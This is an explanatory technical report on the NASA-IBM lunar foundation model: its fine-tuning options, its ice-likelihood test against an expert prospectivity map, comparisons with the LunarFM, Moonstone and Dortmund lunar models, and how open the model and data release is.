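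A frozen encoder is quick to try but risky to rely on. It came first on volcanic patches, where having fewer weights to train probably prevented overfitting. On WAC craters it did very badly, scoring 0.187 with all the labels, below even the 0.208 of a ResNet-50 trained from random weights. When a frozen encoder fails like this, the scores on the training and validation tiles usually both level off early and low. The head can't extract the information it needs from the encoder's output, so more training passes won't help. Surya stalled in the same way on flares when its weights were frozen.

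Full fine-tuning tends to fail by overfitting. The model memorises its few labelled tiles, so the training score keeps rising while the validation score stops rising or falls. A large difference between seeds is another warning sign. On NAC craters, the spread under full fine-tuning was 0.026, nearly three times LoRA's, so a single training run could have produced a model much better or worse than the average. A lower learning rate or a switch to LoRA may fix this.

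LoRA can be too restrictive as well. If its training score levels off well below that of full fine-tuning on the same tiles, the rank is probably too low. Raising the rank from 16 to 32 doubles the added weights in a 768 by 768 layer to 49,152, or 8% of the layer's original weights.

Whichever method they choose, users should also train a randomly initialized control and a network already trained on photographs, such as SwinV2-B, tuning each as carefully as the lunar model. If the lunar model only matches SwinV2-B, as it did on small craters, users can choose whichever network is easier to run.

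## Testing the lunar model on where ice is likely

Fraccaro and colleagues also fine-tuned the lunar model to predict how likely the ground near the poles is to contain water ice. The model beat every baseline, by a wider margin than on the other three tasks. But the correct answers came from a map that experts had calculated from assumptions about ice, so the test measures how well the model reproduces that map. Nobody has yet checked the model's predictions against ice in the ground.

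### Why ice could survive, and the evidence for it

Sunlight turns exposed ice on the Moon directly into vapour. But the Moon's axis is only slightly tilted, so at the poles the Sun stays near the horizon all year, and the floors of some craters never get direct sunlight. Temperatures there can fall to −246 °C, according to IBM Research. Water molecules that reach these "cold traps" freeze into the soil, and NASA says ice could have built up there over billions of years. Soil also protects buried ice from the Sun's heat, so some may survive outside the permanent shadows. The water probably arrived with comets and asteroids, or formed when the solar wind reacted with the soil.

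The most direct evidence of ice comes from Cabeus, a crater near the south pole. In 2009, NASA's LCROSS mission crashed a spent rocket stage into it and detected water in the material thrown up, but that result covers only one spot. Lunar Prospector found extra hydrogen around both poles, but hydrogen can occur in substances other than water.

IBM Research also says that a NASA radar on India's Chandrayaan-1 spacecraft detected ice in 40 small craters near the Moon's north pole. NASA estimated that the craters held 600 million tonnes of ice, but rough ground could have produced the same radar signal.

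SOFIA, a NASA telescope carried on an aeroplane, found water molecules in the lunar soil, which is not the same as finding ice. *The Distribution of Molecular Water in the Lunar South Polar Region* (2023) mapped this water and found concentrations in and around the craters Cabeus, Haworth and Nobile. The water closely followed the shadows, but permanently shadowed ground was too cold to show up well in SOFIA's infrared images, so these observations reveal little about the cold traps.

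No one knows exactly where the ice is, what physical form it takes or how much there is, according to *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (2026), a paper on testing teams of lunar robots. It could be in chunks, fill the gaps between soil grains or coat the grains in a thin frost (diagram caption reproduced by Cowing, 2025, in *Astrochemistry*). A conventional training set would need many places where someone had measured the ice or confirmed there was none. No such set exists, so the SomBench team used an expert map instead.

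### The map the model has to reproduce

Coyan, Siegler and colleagues (2025), in *Prospectivity modeling of the NASA VIPER landing site at Mons Mouton*, estimated where ice is most likely in the top metre of soil. They made the map for VIPER, a NASA rover that will look for ice near the south pole. Coyan works at the US Geological Survey, and USGS says the team borrowed its method from mineral prospecting because data on the poles is scarce. The map combines eight layers:

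- the depth at which ice would be stable
- the highest temperature the surface reaches
- whether the ground is in permanent shadow
- the distance to the nearest permanent shadow
- how much permanent shadow there is nearby
- slope
- curvature
- aspect

The temperatures and ice depths in these layers come from a thermal model that the team calibrated with Diviner data, and the shadows come from calculating whether the Sun ever rises above the local horizon, so none of the layers measures ice. The two layers describing nearby shadow allow for ice that has spread beyond the cold traps.

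The team combined the layers with a fuzzy overlay. GTK's *Fuzzy Logic*, a guide from the Geological Survey of Finland, explains the method. An expert first converts each layer to a score from 0 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable), and a program then combines the scores. Here is an invented example with three layers for one pixel:

| Layer | Value | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature | −170 °C | 0.9 |
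| Depth at which ice would be stable | 10 cm | 0.8 |
| Distance to permanent shadow | 2 km | 0.5 |

One common rule multiplies the scores:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

Another takes the lowest score, which gives 0.5. A third lets favourable layers reinforce one another:

1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.99

The same ground can look poor or excellent depending on the rule for combining the experts' scores, and on the scores themselves. If a rover found plenty of ice 2 kilometres from permanent shadow, the experts might raise the last score from 0.5 to 0.8, which would raise the product from 0.36 to 0.58. Coyan and colleagues designed their map to be adjusted this way as VIPER's data arrives. A lunar model trained on the old map would keep predicting about 0.36 until someone retrained it.

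Other experts have chosen different criteria. For example, USGS's *Moon Ice Favorability Index South Pole 591mp* favours older ground, whereas age is not among Coyan's eight layers.

SomBench's version of the map covers the area within 10° of latitude of each pole at 240 metres per pixel. The lunar model receives the same eight layers the experts used, so a short program containing their rules could produce the map with essentially no error. A network with a low error has learned to imitate those rules from examples.

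If the overlay treats each pixel separately, as in the example above, the correct answer for a pixel depends only on the layers' values there. A very small network, or even a simple regression, might then do well, but neither lunar paper includes such a baseline.

### How the models scored

The dataset consists of square patches 256 pixels, or about 61 kilometres, wide. Both papers list 108 patches for training and 25 for testing, but Fraccaro and colleagues list 23 for validation and Patil and colleagues list 24. Patil and colleagues also give a total of 162, although their three sets add up to 157. That many patches would have a total area slightly larger than both polar regions combined, which means many test patches probably lie next to training patches.

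The main score is the root mean squared error (RMSE). The papers also report the mean absolute error (MAE):

RMSE = √[(1 / *N*) × Σ (*ŷ* − *y*)²]

MAE = (1 / *N*) × Σ |*ŷ* − *y*|

Here *y* is the map's value at a pixel, *ŷ* is the model's prediction and *N* is the number of pixels. If a model is off by 0.01 on three pixels and by 0.05 on a fourth, its MAE is 0.02 and its RMSE is 0.026. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives the large error more weight.

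| Model | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.0293 ± 0.0013 | 0.0197 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.0330 ± 0.0005 | 0.0224 |
| Lunar model, frozen | 0.0357 ± 0.0007 | 0.0246 |
| SwinV2-B (photographs) | 0.0377 ± 0.0004 | 0.0256 |
| Random-start control | 0.0397 ± 0.0004 | 0.0271 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B (photographs) | 0.0439 ± 0.0008 | 0.0298 |
| ConvNeXt-B (photographs) | 0.0442 ± 0.0008 | 0.0301 |
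| DaViT-B (photographs) | 0.0469 ± 0.0007 | 0.0321 |
| ResNet-50 (random start) | 0.0695 ± 0.0007 | 0.0495 |
| ResNet-50 (photographs) | 0.0788 ± 0.0004 | 0.0568 |
| ViT-B (photographs) | 0.0917 ± 0.0009 | 0.0674 |

The fully fine-tuned lunar model's lead over SwinV2-B is about 14 times its standard error across the five training runs, so random variation between runs can't explain it. But both models' predictions match the target map very closely. The published scores imply that predicting the map's average value everywhere would give an RMSE of about 0.27. SwinV2-B accounts for 98.1% of the variation in the map and the lunar model for 98.8%.

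### Where the 22% and 23% come from

IBM announced that the model reduced error by up to 22% compared with SwinV2-B. This is the difference in RMSE:

(0.0377 − 0.0293) / 0.0377 = 22%

The press release's subheading has a higher figure. It says the model exceeds "widely used methods by up to 23%" at identifying features such as craters and potential ice deposits, but it doesn't name the measure. The figure matches the MAE on the ice test:

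(0.0256 − 0.0197) / 0.0256 = 23%

Both percentages come from full fine-tuning. The LoRA version reduced SwinV2-B's RMSE by only 12%.

The model predicted a score for every pixel, and its scores came 22% closer to the experts' scores. IBM describes the task as finding areas with "high potential for lunar ice", which is fair if the reader knows that the expert map defines the potential. IBM Research's description is more misleading, because it says the model cut its "error rate" by 22% when identifying whether a dark polar crater might contain ice. That sounds as if the model had sorted craters into icy and dry ones and made fewer mistakes.

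### What comes from the design and what from pretraining

The random-start control beat every baseline except SwinV2-B. Fraccaro and colleagues attribute this to the model's design, which has a separate input for each kind of data. They say the baselines received all the data stacked as one image with nine bands, two of them for aspect.

The ViT-B result is consistent with this explanation. ViT-B has an encoder of the same standard size as the lunar model's, but its RMSE was more than twice the control's. However, ViT-B also normally uses patches twice as wide as the lunar model's were here, which makes sharp edges harder to reproduce. Pretraining on photographs may even have hurt its performance on such unfamiliar input, since ResNet-50 did better from a random start.

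Keeping the inputs separate also requires more computation. Eight layers of 1,024 patches produce 8,192 tokens, so the encoder compares 64 times as many pairs of tokens as it would for a single stacked image with patches of the same size.

Pretraining accounts for the rest of the improvement, a 26% drop in error from 0.0397 to 0.0293. Part of this drop could come from the training recipe, because only the pretrained model used layer-wise learning rates. But the frozen version, whose pretrained encoder weights stayed fixed, still had an error 10% lower than the control's, so lunar pretraining did help, even though it had included only two of the eight layers, slope and aspect, as images.

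The design explanation is less certain because the two papers describe the baselines differently. Patil and colleagues write that a "multimodal fusion decoder" combined the features from the baseline networks, which suggests that the networks processed the layers separately. But the baseline scores are identical in both papers, as they were for NAC craters, so both probably describe the same runs. If the baselines did process the layers separately, the design explanation would be much weaker. The released fine-tuning code should show which description is right. A direct test would give SwinV2-B separate inputs, or give the lunar model a stacked image, and change nothing else.

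### The trial with fewer layers

Fraccaro and colleagues also started with only slope and aspect and added the other layers one at a time, training each version with three random seeds. They compared the lunar model with ConvNeXt-B. The table gives the RMSE.

| Number of layers | Layer added | Lunar model | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Slope and aspect only | 0.1981 | 0.2083 |
| 3 | Depth at which ice would be stable | 0.0434 | 0.0614 |
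| 4 | Highest temperature | 0.0412 | 0.0522 |
| 5 | Permanent shadow | 0.0393 | 0.0513 |
| 6 | Amount of shadow nearby | 0.0403 | 0.0509 |
| 7 | Distance to shadow | 0.0398 | 0.0517 |
| 8 | Curvature | 0.0288 | 0.0437 |

With three layers, the lunar model did about as well as ConvNeXt-B with all eight. SwinV2-B, a stronger baseline, scored 0.0377 with eight layers, and the lunar model beat that score only when it used all eight.

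Adding the ice-depth layer improved both models the most, cutting the lunar model's error by 78%. This layer already reflects temperature, and therefore shadow and slope, which may be why the next four layers helped so little. The team added the layers in only one order, so the table doesn't show how much each one matters by itself. Temperature might have produced the large drop in error if it had been added first.

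Fraccaro and colleagues say the trial shows that pretraining helps with as few as three layers. But they did not run a three-layer control with random starting weights, so the model's design could also explain the lead.

The trial is more useful as evidence that the model can learn to use new kinds of data. Scientists will often want to add a map that was not part of pretraining, and here the model learned to use several such maps after training on 108 patches. The patches cover few places, but they contain about 7 million pixels, each with a target value. The target is also more consistent than the incomplete crater labels, which makes the test a good way to compare how networks combine layers. However, the test gives no reason to trust the lunar model over the expert map on where the ice is.

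### Checking the predictions against real ice

A test of ice prediction would need measurements that were not used to make the map. Researchers could do a rough check now with Lunar Prospector's hydrogen data, which is not among the eight layers. They would average the model's predictions over each 15-kilometre pixel and see whether pixels with higher averages also have more hydrogen. But each of those pixels covers about 3,900 of the model's pixels, so the check could not show whether the model's predictions pointed to the right crater.

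A better test needs instruments on the ground. NASA set out a plan in a technical memorandum on finding usable water, combining a map of favourable places with more orbital data and landed missions that measure the water directly. Researchers would have to measure places where the model predicts little ice as well as places where it predicts a lot. They should also score the expert map on the same sites, because the lunar model adds nothing to ice prediction unless it does better than the map it learned from.

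VIPER is the mission best suited to this because its drill reaches about a metre down, the same depth the map covers, and NASA plans to sample four kinds of ground that differ in depth and temperature. NASA (2026) gave an update on its lunar rovers on 20 October, and Xinhua's *美航空航天局公布月球车最新研发进展及任务规划* (2026) reports that VIPER is fully assembled and in final tests in Houston. Blue Origin's Blue Moon Mark 1 lander is due to take the rover to the south polar region in 2027, where it should drive more than 30 kilometres, according to Xinhua's *NASA advances lunar rover development for future Moon Base* (2026).

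Even a straight drive of 30 kilometres would cross only about 125 of the map's pixels, all in one region, so good results there would not show that the model works at the other pole. Coyan and colleagues also plan to adjust their map with VIPER's data, after which the same data can no longer be used to test the map independently. For an independent test, researchers would need to publish the lunar model's predictions before the rover starts work, or keep some drilling sites out of the adjustment.

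China's Chang'e-7 could provide measurements from another site. The mission combines an orbiter, a lander, a rover and a hopping probe. The hopper is designed to enter permanent shadow, probably near Shackleton crater, and measure the water there. If it succeeds, researchers could compare its readings with the model's predictions for the same ground. Xinhua's *Carrier rocket for China's Chang'e-7 lunar probe arrives at launch site* (2026) said the mission would launch in the second half of 2026. CNA's *China hunts for lunar ice in one of solar system's coldest places* (2026) reported on 21 August that the launch was imminent, but on 25 August Space Daily's *China built Chang’e‑7 to place a rover and hopping probe* (2026) described the mission as delayed.

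## Choosing among the open lunar models

By July 2026, two other groups had released foundation models of the Moon. Nobody has tested either against the NASA-IBM model on the same task, so the choice depends mainly on the scale, region and measurements a project needs.

*LunarFM* (Girona-Mata, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from a research partnership between the Luxembourg Space Agency, the European Space Resources Innovation Centre and Trillium Technologies. *Moonstone* (Prasad and Mazumder, 2026) presents a model and six test tasks built at the Finnish Meteorological Institute and the German Climate Computing Centre. *The Moon's Many Faces* (Sander, Tenthoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an older and much narrower model from TU Dortmund University, whose researchers worked with images of the Apollo landing sites.

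| | LunarFM | Moonstone | Dortmund model | NASA-IBM model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in pretraining | 18 | 28 | 4 | 9 as images, up to 28 as averages |
| Pixel size at the equator | About 135 m | About 237 m | 0.5 m | 100 m and 1 m |
| Width of one example at the equator | 15 km | 61 km | 112 m | 25.6 km or 256 m |
| Coverage | 70°S to 70°N | Whole Moon, with gaps | Six Apollo sites | Whole Moon at 100 m, under 1% at 1 m |
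| Released | Data, weights, embeddings, tutorials | Data, weights, code, tests | Nothing announced | Data, weights, code, tests |

### LunarFM: 768 numbers for each place

LunarFM divides the Moon's surface between 70°S and 70°N into 201,600 half-degree squares called chips. Its 18 data layers, from six instruments on three missions, cover visible and ultraviolet light, elevation, temperature, rocks, radar and gravity. The training program resizes every layer to 112 × 112 pixels, cuts it into small patches and hides 85% of them. The model then predicts the hidden pixel values and is scored by squared error, as Prithvi was.

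An extra token, which belongs to no patch or layer, gathers information from the whole chip. After training, this token's 768 numbers serve as the chip's description, or embedding. A chip has 18 × 112 × 112 = 225,792 numbers, so the embedding is 294 times smaller. At four bytes per number, the embeddings for all the chips would take up about 620 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

To find places like a given one, a program looks for the embeddings at the smallest distance from it:

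distance = √[Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²]

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the 768 numbers for the two chips, after rescaling. Girona-Mata and colleagues show an example of such a search but give no score for it.

They did check a titanium map against a published one. They trained a random forest, a simple model made of many decision trees, on the embeddings of only ten chips, five from areas that geologists had marked as rich in titanium and five with very little. Its predictions for the rest of the mapped area had a correlation of 0.784 with the published map. With ten randomly chosen chips, the correlation averaged 0.653 and varied ten times as much between trials.

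This is weaker evidence than it looks, because scientists calculated the published map from ultraviolet and visible WAC images, and LunarFM's inputs include the same camera's seven bands. The team also did not train a random forest on the original layers, so it is unclear how much the pretraining helped. Girona-Mata and colleagues list that comparison as future work.

In another test, a classifier used the embeddings to predict the main kind of ground in each chip, out of 49 kinds on a US Geological Survey map. Its accuracy was 33.6% when the test chips lay in diagonal bands between the training bands. Accuracy fell to 19.8% when the team held out the easternmost fifth of longitudes, and to 14.6% with the northernmost fifth of latitudes held out. Some kinds of ground occur mostly in one region, so a classifier trained elsewhere has few or no examples of them to learn from.

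### Moonstone: masking by groups of instruments

Moonstone's 28 data layers fall into seven groups, such as gravity, radar and heat. It is the only one of these models to include infrared spectra from the Moon Mineralogy Mapper, a NASA instrument on India's Chandrayaan-1. Two of the eight spectral bands respond to water and hydroxyl, a related molecule.

The groups cover very different shares of the Moon, from about 17% for radar to 100% for gravity. In half of the training steps, the program hides less of the groups with poor coverage:

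hidden share = 0.75 + 0.15 × (*c* − *c̄*)

Here *c* is the group's coverage and *c̄* is the average over all groups, 0.761. The formula gives 0.75 + 0.15 × (0.174 − 0.761) = 0.66 for radar and 0.79 for gravity. In the other half of the steps, the program shows one or two groups in full and hides 90% of the others, so the model might have to predict temperature mostly from elevation.

The encoder ignores an instrument's group wherever that instrument has no data. When Prasad and Mazumder removed this rule, accuracy on the geological map fell by 4.6 percentage points, more than when they removed any other part of the training method. Like LunarFM, the model predicts pixel values rather than codes. It has about 102 million weights and took 40 processor-hours to train, compared with 1,100 for the NASA-IBM model's final run.

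The table shows the fine-tuned model's results. R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions account for.

| Task | Measure | Baseline without pretraining | Moonstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of ground (49 classes) | Accuracy, % | 40.1 | 56.3 |
| Age of the surface (5 classes) | Accuracy, % | 58.7 | 73.2 |
| Craters over 10 km wide | Mean IoU, % | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| Lava plains or highlands | Mean IoU, % | 90.1 | 93.6 |
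| Iron and titanium | R² | 0.802 | 0.908 |
| Heat layers from the other layers | R² | 0.941 | 0.987 |

Prasad and Mazumder describe the baseline in the main text as the same encoder with random weights, which would make it a proper control, but in the supplement as a small network with three convolutional layers. If the supplement is right, the gains come partly from using a larger network. The crater result has a better comparison, a U-Net built for that task, which scored 71.2%.

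The iron and titanium scores are the least informative because the target maps are also among the model's 28 inputs, and the paper doesn't mention hiding them for this test.

The random split put neighbouring squares in the training and test sets, and pretraining covered the whole Moon, including the test areas. In a harder test, the researchers trained on labels from within 60° of the equator and tested between 70° and 80° latitude. Accuracy on the geological map fell to 51.2%, but the baseline also fell, to 36.8%.

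In Moonstone, Prasad and Mazumder also fine-tuned three Earth models on lunar tasks, a comparison missing from the NASA-IBM work. On the geological map, SatMAE, an earlier model for satellite images, reached 41.3%, TerraMind 41.6% and Prithvi-EO-2.0 42.0%, hardly better than the baseline's 40.1%. This supports the NASA-IBM team's decision not to start from TerraMind's Earth-trained weights. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an added layer converted the 28 lunar channels into the number each Earth model takes as input, which may have discarded useful detail.

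### The Dortmund model: terrain from a single photograph

The model by Sander and colleagues converts between four layers: a greyscale image, elevation, the direction the ground faces at each point, and albedo (how reflective the ground is). It has 30 million weights and, like the NASA-IBM model, learns by predicting codes for hidden patches.

The team used six NAC images, training on five Apollo sites and testing on the Apollo 11 site. It cut the five training images into 1.7 million pieces that overlap heavily, so the training set covers far less ground than 1.7 million separate pieces would. The Sun was between 41° and 49° from overhead in all six images, so the test did not include long polar shadows.

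Sander and colleagues scored the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images:

SSIM = [(2*μ*₁*μ*₂ + *c*₁)(2*σ*₁₂ + *c*₂)] / [(*μ*₁² + *μ*₂² + *c*₁)(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + *c*₂)]

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the images' average brightnesses, *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² their variances, and *σ*₁₂ their covariance. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by zero. For elevation predicted from a single photograph, the highest score was 0.769. The scores cited for two other methods are 0.608 and 0.93, though on different data.

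The score compares shaded pictures of the terrain, so it is a poor measure of absolute height. Even with the three other layers as input, the typical height error was 61 metres, on terrain spanning 356 metres. The "true" elevations were also not independent measurements, because an older program had calculated them from the shading in the same photographs, using a coarser elevation map as a guide.

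### Which claims to be first hold up

Trillium Technologies' *Talking to the Moon* (2026), a press release of 14 January, introduced LunarFM as the world's first multimodal foundation model for lunar exploration and resources. The title of the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Lunar-FM World's first AI foundation model built specifically for the Moon* makes a broader claim. But Sander and colleagues had already called their own multimodal lunar model a foundation model in May 2025. For the broader claim to stand, LunarFM's makers would have to argue that that model, trained on five photographs, doesn't deserve the name.

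*LunarFM*, a 2026 workshop abstract by Girona-Mata, Goski and colleagues, made the narrower claim that its model was the first foundation model designed to unify data from multiple lunar instruments in one shared representation. This is more defensible, but in 2025 NASA and IBM had already presented Soma, which Zadrozny and Wittmann describe as combining images from both of the orbiter's cameras with elevation and geophysical maps. LunarFM has the better claim to be first only if Soma's conference abstract doesn't count because no model was released with it. The July paper on LunarFM drops the word "first".

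The names can also cause confusion. An early NASA-IBM abstract, *From Orbits to Insights*, used "LunarFM" for NASA's own planned model.

IBM's press release accurately calls the NASA-IBM model "one of the first". IBM Research goes further, calling it the first to integrate a range of modalities, viewing angles and spatial scales. LunarFM and Moonstone had already combined many modalities, and their source maps had different resolutions, but neither takes Sun and camera angles as inputs or trains on images at two scales. Among the released models, the NASA-IBM model is therefore the first to combine all three.

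The LunarFM and Moonstone papers announced public datasets in July, before SomBench, so TechRadar's *IBM is launching a new open source AI model* is wrong to call SomBench the first unified public lunar dataset ready for machine learning. SomBench is the only one of the three with images at 1 metre per pixel. Judging by the published record, Moonstone's claim to be the first multimodal benchmark for lunar foundation models appears correct, since LunarFM's developers call their own tests illustrative.

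### What a fair comparison would need

Fraccaro and colleagues discuss LunarFM and the Dortmund model but did not test them, and they don't mention Moonstone. Girona-Mata and colleagues call Moonstone complementary to their work but did not test it either.

The closest to a shared task is the 49-class geological map, on which LunarFM scored 33.6% and Moonstone 56.3%. These scores don't show that Moonstone is better, because the tests differed. Each model predicted the main kind of ground in an area, but a Moonstone square covers 16 times as much ground as a LunarFM chip. Moonstone's score also comes from fine-tuning and a random split, while LunarFM's comes from fixed embeddings and a split into separate bands. With its encoder frozen, Moonstone scored 52.4%.

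A fair test would compare all three released models on the same labelled squares, between 70°S and 70°N, where all of them have data. None of the models should have been pretrained on those squares. SomBench's test zones partly overlap with LunarFM's test bands, but Moonstone was pretrained on the whole Moon, so someone would have to retrain it without the shared areas, which would take only 40 processor-hours.

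The geological map would be a reasonable first task, and large craters a reasonable second. Titanium would be a poor choice because the usual titanium map is derived from layers the models already receive. Researchers should run each task twice, once with all the layers each model supports, to see which is most useful in practice, and once with only visible images and elevation, to learn more about the effect of pretraining. For comparison, both runs need a copy of each model with random starting weights, a photograph-trained network such as SwinV2-B, and a random forest on the raw layers. All should be tuned with equal care and trained on several amounts of labelled data.

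The Dortmund model needs a separate test at metre scale. Its weights are not available, so researchers would have to retrain it first. They could then compare its elevations with maps made from pairs of NAC images at sites new to both models.

### Which model to try first

The NASA-IBM model is the only released option of the three for small craters, volcanic patches or anything else that needs 1-metre images. It is also the natural choice for craters a kilometre or two wide, which span 10 to 20 pixels in its WAC images but only four to eight in Moonstone's. SwinV2-B is also worth running because it matched the NASA-IBM model at metre scale.

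LunarFM suits a geologist who has a few known sites and wants to find similar regions without training a large network. Its standard embeddings can't locate anything within a chip. The chips also narrow from 15 kilometres at the equator to 5 near 70° latitude, so two embeddings may describe areas of different sizes.

Moonstone is the better starting point for regional maps that depend on infrared spectra. Moonstone and LunarFM were both trained on full maps of heat, radar and gravity, whereas the NASA-IBM model was trained on averaged heat and gravity data and probably no radar data. Users can add such maps to the NASA-IBM model during fine-tuning, but they will need labels to train it to use them.

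LunarFM has no data beyond 70° latitude, and most of Moonstone's instruments have limited coverage there. The NASA-IBM model is the first to try for ice, since it is the only one tested on predicting where ice is likely.

None of the papers names a licence. Anyone planning to redistribute a model or use it commercially should check the terms for the weights, the code and the data separately on each download page.

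## Releasing the models and data openly

NASA and IBM have released the lunar model's weights, training data, pretraining settings, fine-tuning code and test sets. Outside groups can use these to adapt the model or repeat its tests on modest equipment. Pretraining it again would be harder, because neither lunar paper lists the pretraining code among the released files. IBM calls the release open source, but without that code it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

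### What an open release can contain

A full release has seven parts:

- weights, to run and adapt the model
- training data, to see what the model learned from or to train another one
- training code, to repeat the pretraining
- settings, such as the learning rate, without which the same code would produce a different model
- fine-tuning code, to adapt the model the way its developers did
- test sets, to compare models on the same examples
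- a licence, which gives legal permission to use, change and share the other parts

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Developers therefore have to release the weights and the complete code used to prepare the data and to train and run the model. They must also describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They may keep data private if they can't legally share it, but they still have to describe it.

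A model with open weights meets only part of this definition. The Open Source Initiative uses the term "open weights" for models whose developers share the final weights but not the training code or full details of the data. Other people can fine-tune such a model, but they can't repeat its training or fully check what went into it.

### What NASA and IBM released

The releases have become more complete over time, especially in their data.

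| Part | Earth models | Weather model | Sun model | Moon model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both versions | Both versions | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | NASA's HLS archive | NASA's MERRA-2 archive | Prepared images | Prepared tiles |
| Fine-tuning code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned networks | For several tasks | For several tasks | For flares | SwinV2-B and ResNet-50, for comparison |
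| Test sets | Mostly from other groups | Mostly later years of MERRA-2 | Six tasks | Four tasks |

IBM and NASA say the fine-tuned Earth and weather models come with code to help users get started. To repeat an Earth model's pretraining from NASA's archive, a group would have to select and prepare millions of image pieces. For the Moon, Fraccaro and colleagues say the released tiles are exactly the ones they used.

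They also provide the pretraining settings as a configuration file beside the weights, but they list code only for fine-tuning. Patil and colleagues supply a program that loads the tiles into a network, but they don't list the one that made the tiles. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires both data-processing code and training code, so the release meets it only if the project's code repositories contain more than the papers list. Even so, the release is much more open than one that shares only weights, because its training data and settings are public.

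Each licence covers only part of the release. NASA lists the lunar dataset on Amazon's registry of open data under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the data if they credit the source and note any changes. Users can download it without an Amazon account. The registry entry links to documentation for the pretraining tiles. The test sets are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so users should check the terms there too.

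The model's weights are reportedly under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification, but users should confirm the licence on the download page.

### NASA's open-science rules

NASA's Science Mission Directorate has had a policy on open scientific information, SPD-41a, since 2 December 2022, a month after NASA and IBM signed their first annex. According to NASA's *Science Information Policy* page, researchers under the policy share their data and software when they publish or when their funding ends. The aim is to let other scientists check results and build on them.

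NASA's *SMD Science Information Policy (SPD-41a)* covers the data used to train AI models. According to its questions and answers, researchers must share training data that others would need to validate a scientific finding. They must also archive configuration files needed to reproduce a result. Exemptions may apply to commercial data with a ban on sharing and to test data that must stay hidden so that new models can be judged independently.

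The lunar team published its test tiles along with the answers. This lets anyone check a score, but it also lets developers keep adjusting a model until it does well on those tiles. The volcanic-patch test is especially vulnerable to this because it has only ten tiles. A second, hidden test set would help, and NASA's rules appear to allow one.

It is less clear whether NASA's policy requires the release of the lunar pretraining code. NASA's *Open-Source Science Guidance* (2025) includes machine learning in its definition of research software. By the day a peer-reviewed paper appears, researchers must release any software needed to validate its conclusions. But the policy exempts software that intellectual-property law or an existing licence prevents them from sharing, and IBM may have written some of the code at its own expense. For now, NASA is concentrating on helping researchers comply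 rather than penalising those who don't.

In two respects, the lunar release differs from what NASA recommends or may be incomplete:

- NASA recommends a Creative Commons Zero licence for data with no other restrictions, which would not require users to credit anyone. SomBench's licence does require credit, possibly because the dataset includes maps made by Japanese teams and independent researchers.
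- The fine-tuning code is on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing code. NASA encourages this but also requires an archived copy with a permanent identifier, which GitHub alone does not provide.

Releasing the models also helps NASA get more science out of its missions. Rahul Ramachandran told NASA that the team wants to be transparent about "what data went into it, how it was tested". This openness lets others check claims about the models, including the percentages in the press releases.

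### IBM's interests

IBM benefits from outside help with the models. Juan Bernabé-Moreno says open development let the team draw on other groups' expertise and was key to building models with broad uses so quickly. He also expects the work with NASA to help IBM build its foundation model for the electrical grid, as the company wants to prepare the grid for a wider variety of energy sources.

IBM also sells products around the free models. It has made what it calls enterprise-ready versions of the Prithvi models under its Granite brand. In the workflow described in a technical note from IBM Research, a user starts fine-tuning in IBM's Geospatial Studio, which passes the job to TerraTorch. IBM's commercial platform, watsonx.ai, then deploys the finished model, and Geospatial Studio sends it new images to analyse.

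Users can run TerraTorch on their own computers without Geospatial Studio or watsonx.ai. But scientists who learn to use a NASA-IBM model also learn a tool that works with IBM's paid service, so IBM has a commercial reason to give the base model away.

IBM Research suggests that quantum computers, another of IBM's businesses, could eventually handle some of the simulations in lunar research. The lunar model itself does not use quantum computing.

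### What an outside group could rebuild

The table gives the approximate resources needed for four levels of reuse. The storage figures are calculated from tile sizes, assuming four bytes per value and no compression.

| Goal | Storage | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Run or adapt the model | About 0.35 GB for the encoder, plus the user's images | Usually one graphics processor |
| Repeat the four main tests | Under 10 GB of test data | 285 fine-tuning runs |
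| Pretrain the model again | About 18 TB of image layers | 1,100 H100 processor-hours, plus the tokenizers |
| Remake the dataset | The raw images and maps, plus about 42 TB for the result | Not published |

#### Repeating the tests

Repeating the tests is the cheapest way to check the published claims. Fraccaro and colleagues trained 11 versions or baselines on each task except volcanic patches, which had 13. They used five random seeds for each, and two amounts of training data for the WAC craters:

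(11 × 2 × 5) + (11 × 5) + (13 × 5) + (11 × 5) = 285 runs

This excludes their trial with fewer ice layers. Checking a single claim takes far fewer runs. A group would need ten, five for each model, to test the lead over SwinV2-B on WAC craters.

Patil and colleagues say the fine-tuned weights of their two comparison networks have been released, so a user can run those networks on the test tiles and compare the scores with the published ones without any training.

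#### Pretraining again

SomBench consists of about 43 million files, with each layer of each tile in its own file. A group can therefore download only the nine layers that the model received as images:

WAC tiles: 4.24 million values × 4 bytes × 963,609 tiles ≈ 16 TB

NAC tiles: 0.38 million values × 4 bytes × 1,000,113 tiles ≈ 1.5 TB

Compression and leaving out the test tiles would both reduce this. The group would also need the averages from the other maps, but it could calculate them one file at a time without storing everything.

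Downloading the full 42.48 terabytes would take almost four days at a steady gigabit per second. Users can instead rent processors in Amazon's Oregon data region, where the files are stored.

At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the final training run would cost about $3,300. Training the nine tokenizers, which turn image squares into codes, could add at least as much. If each of their 740 total passes over the data covered every training tile of its track, the tokenizers processed about 557 million examples, compared with 230 million in the main run. Each tokenizer handles only one layer, so the costs are not directly comparable.

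According to the paper's entry for the release, it will contain "pretrained checkpoints". If these include the tokenizers, a group could skip training them, but it would still have to write any missing training code, perhaps starting from TerraMind's published method.

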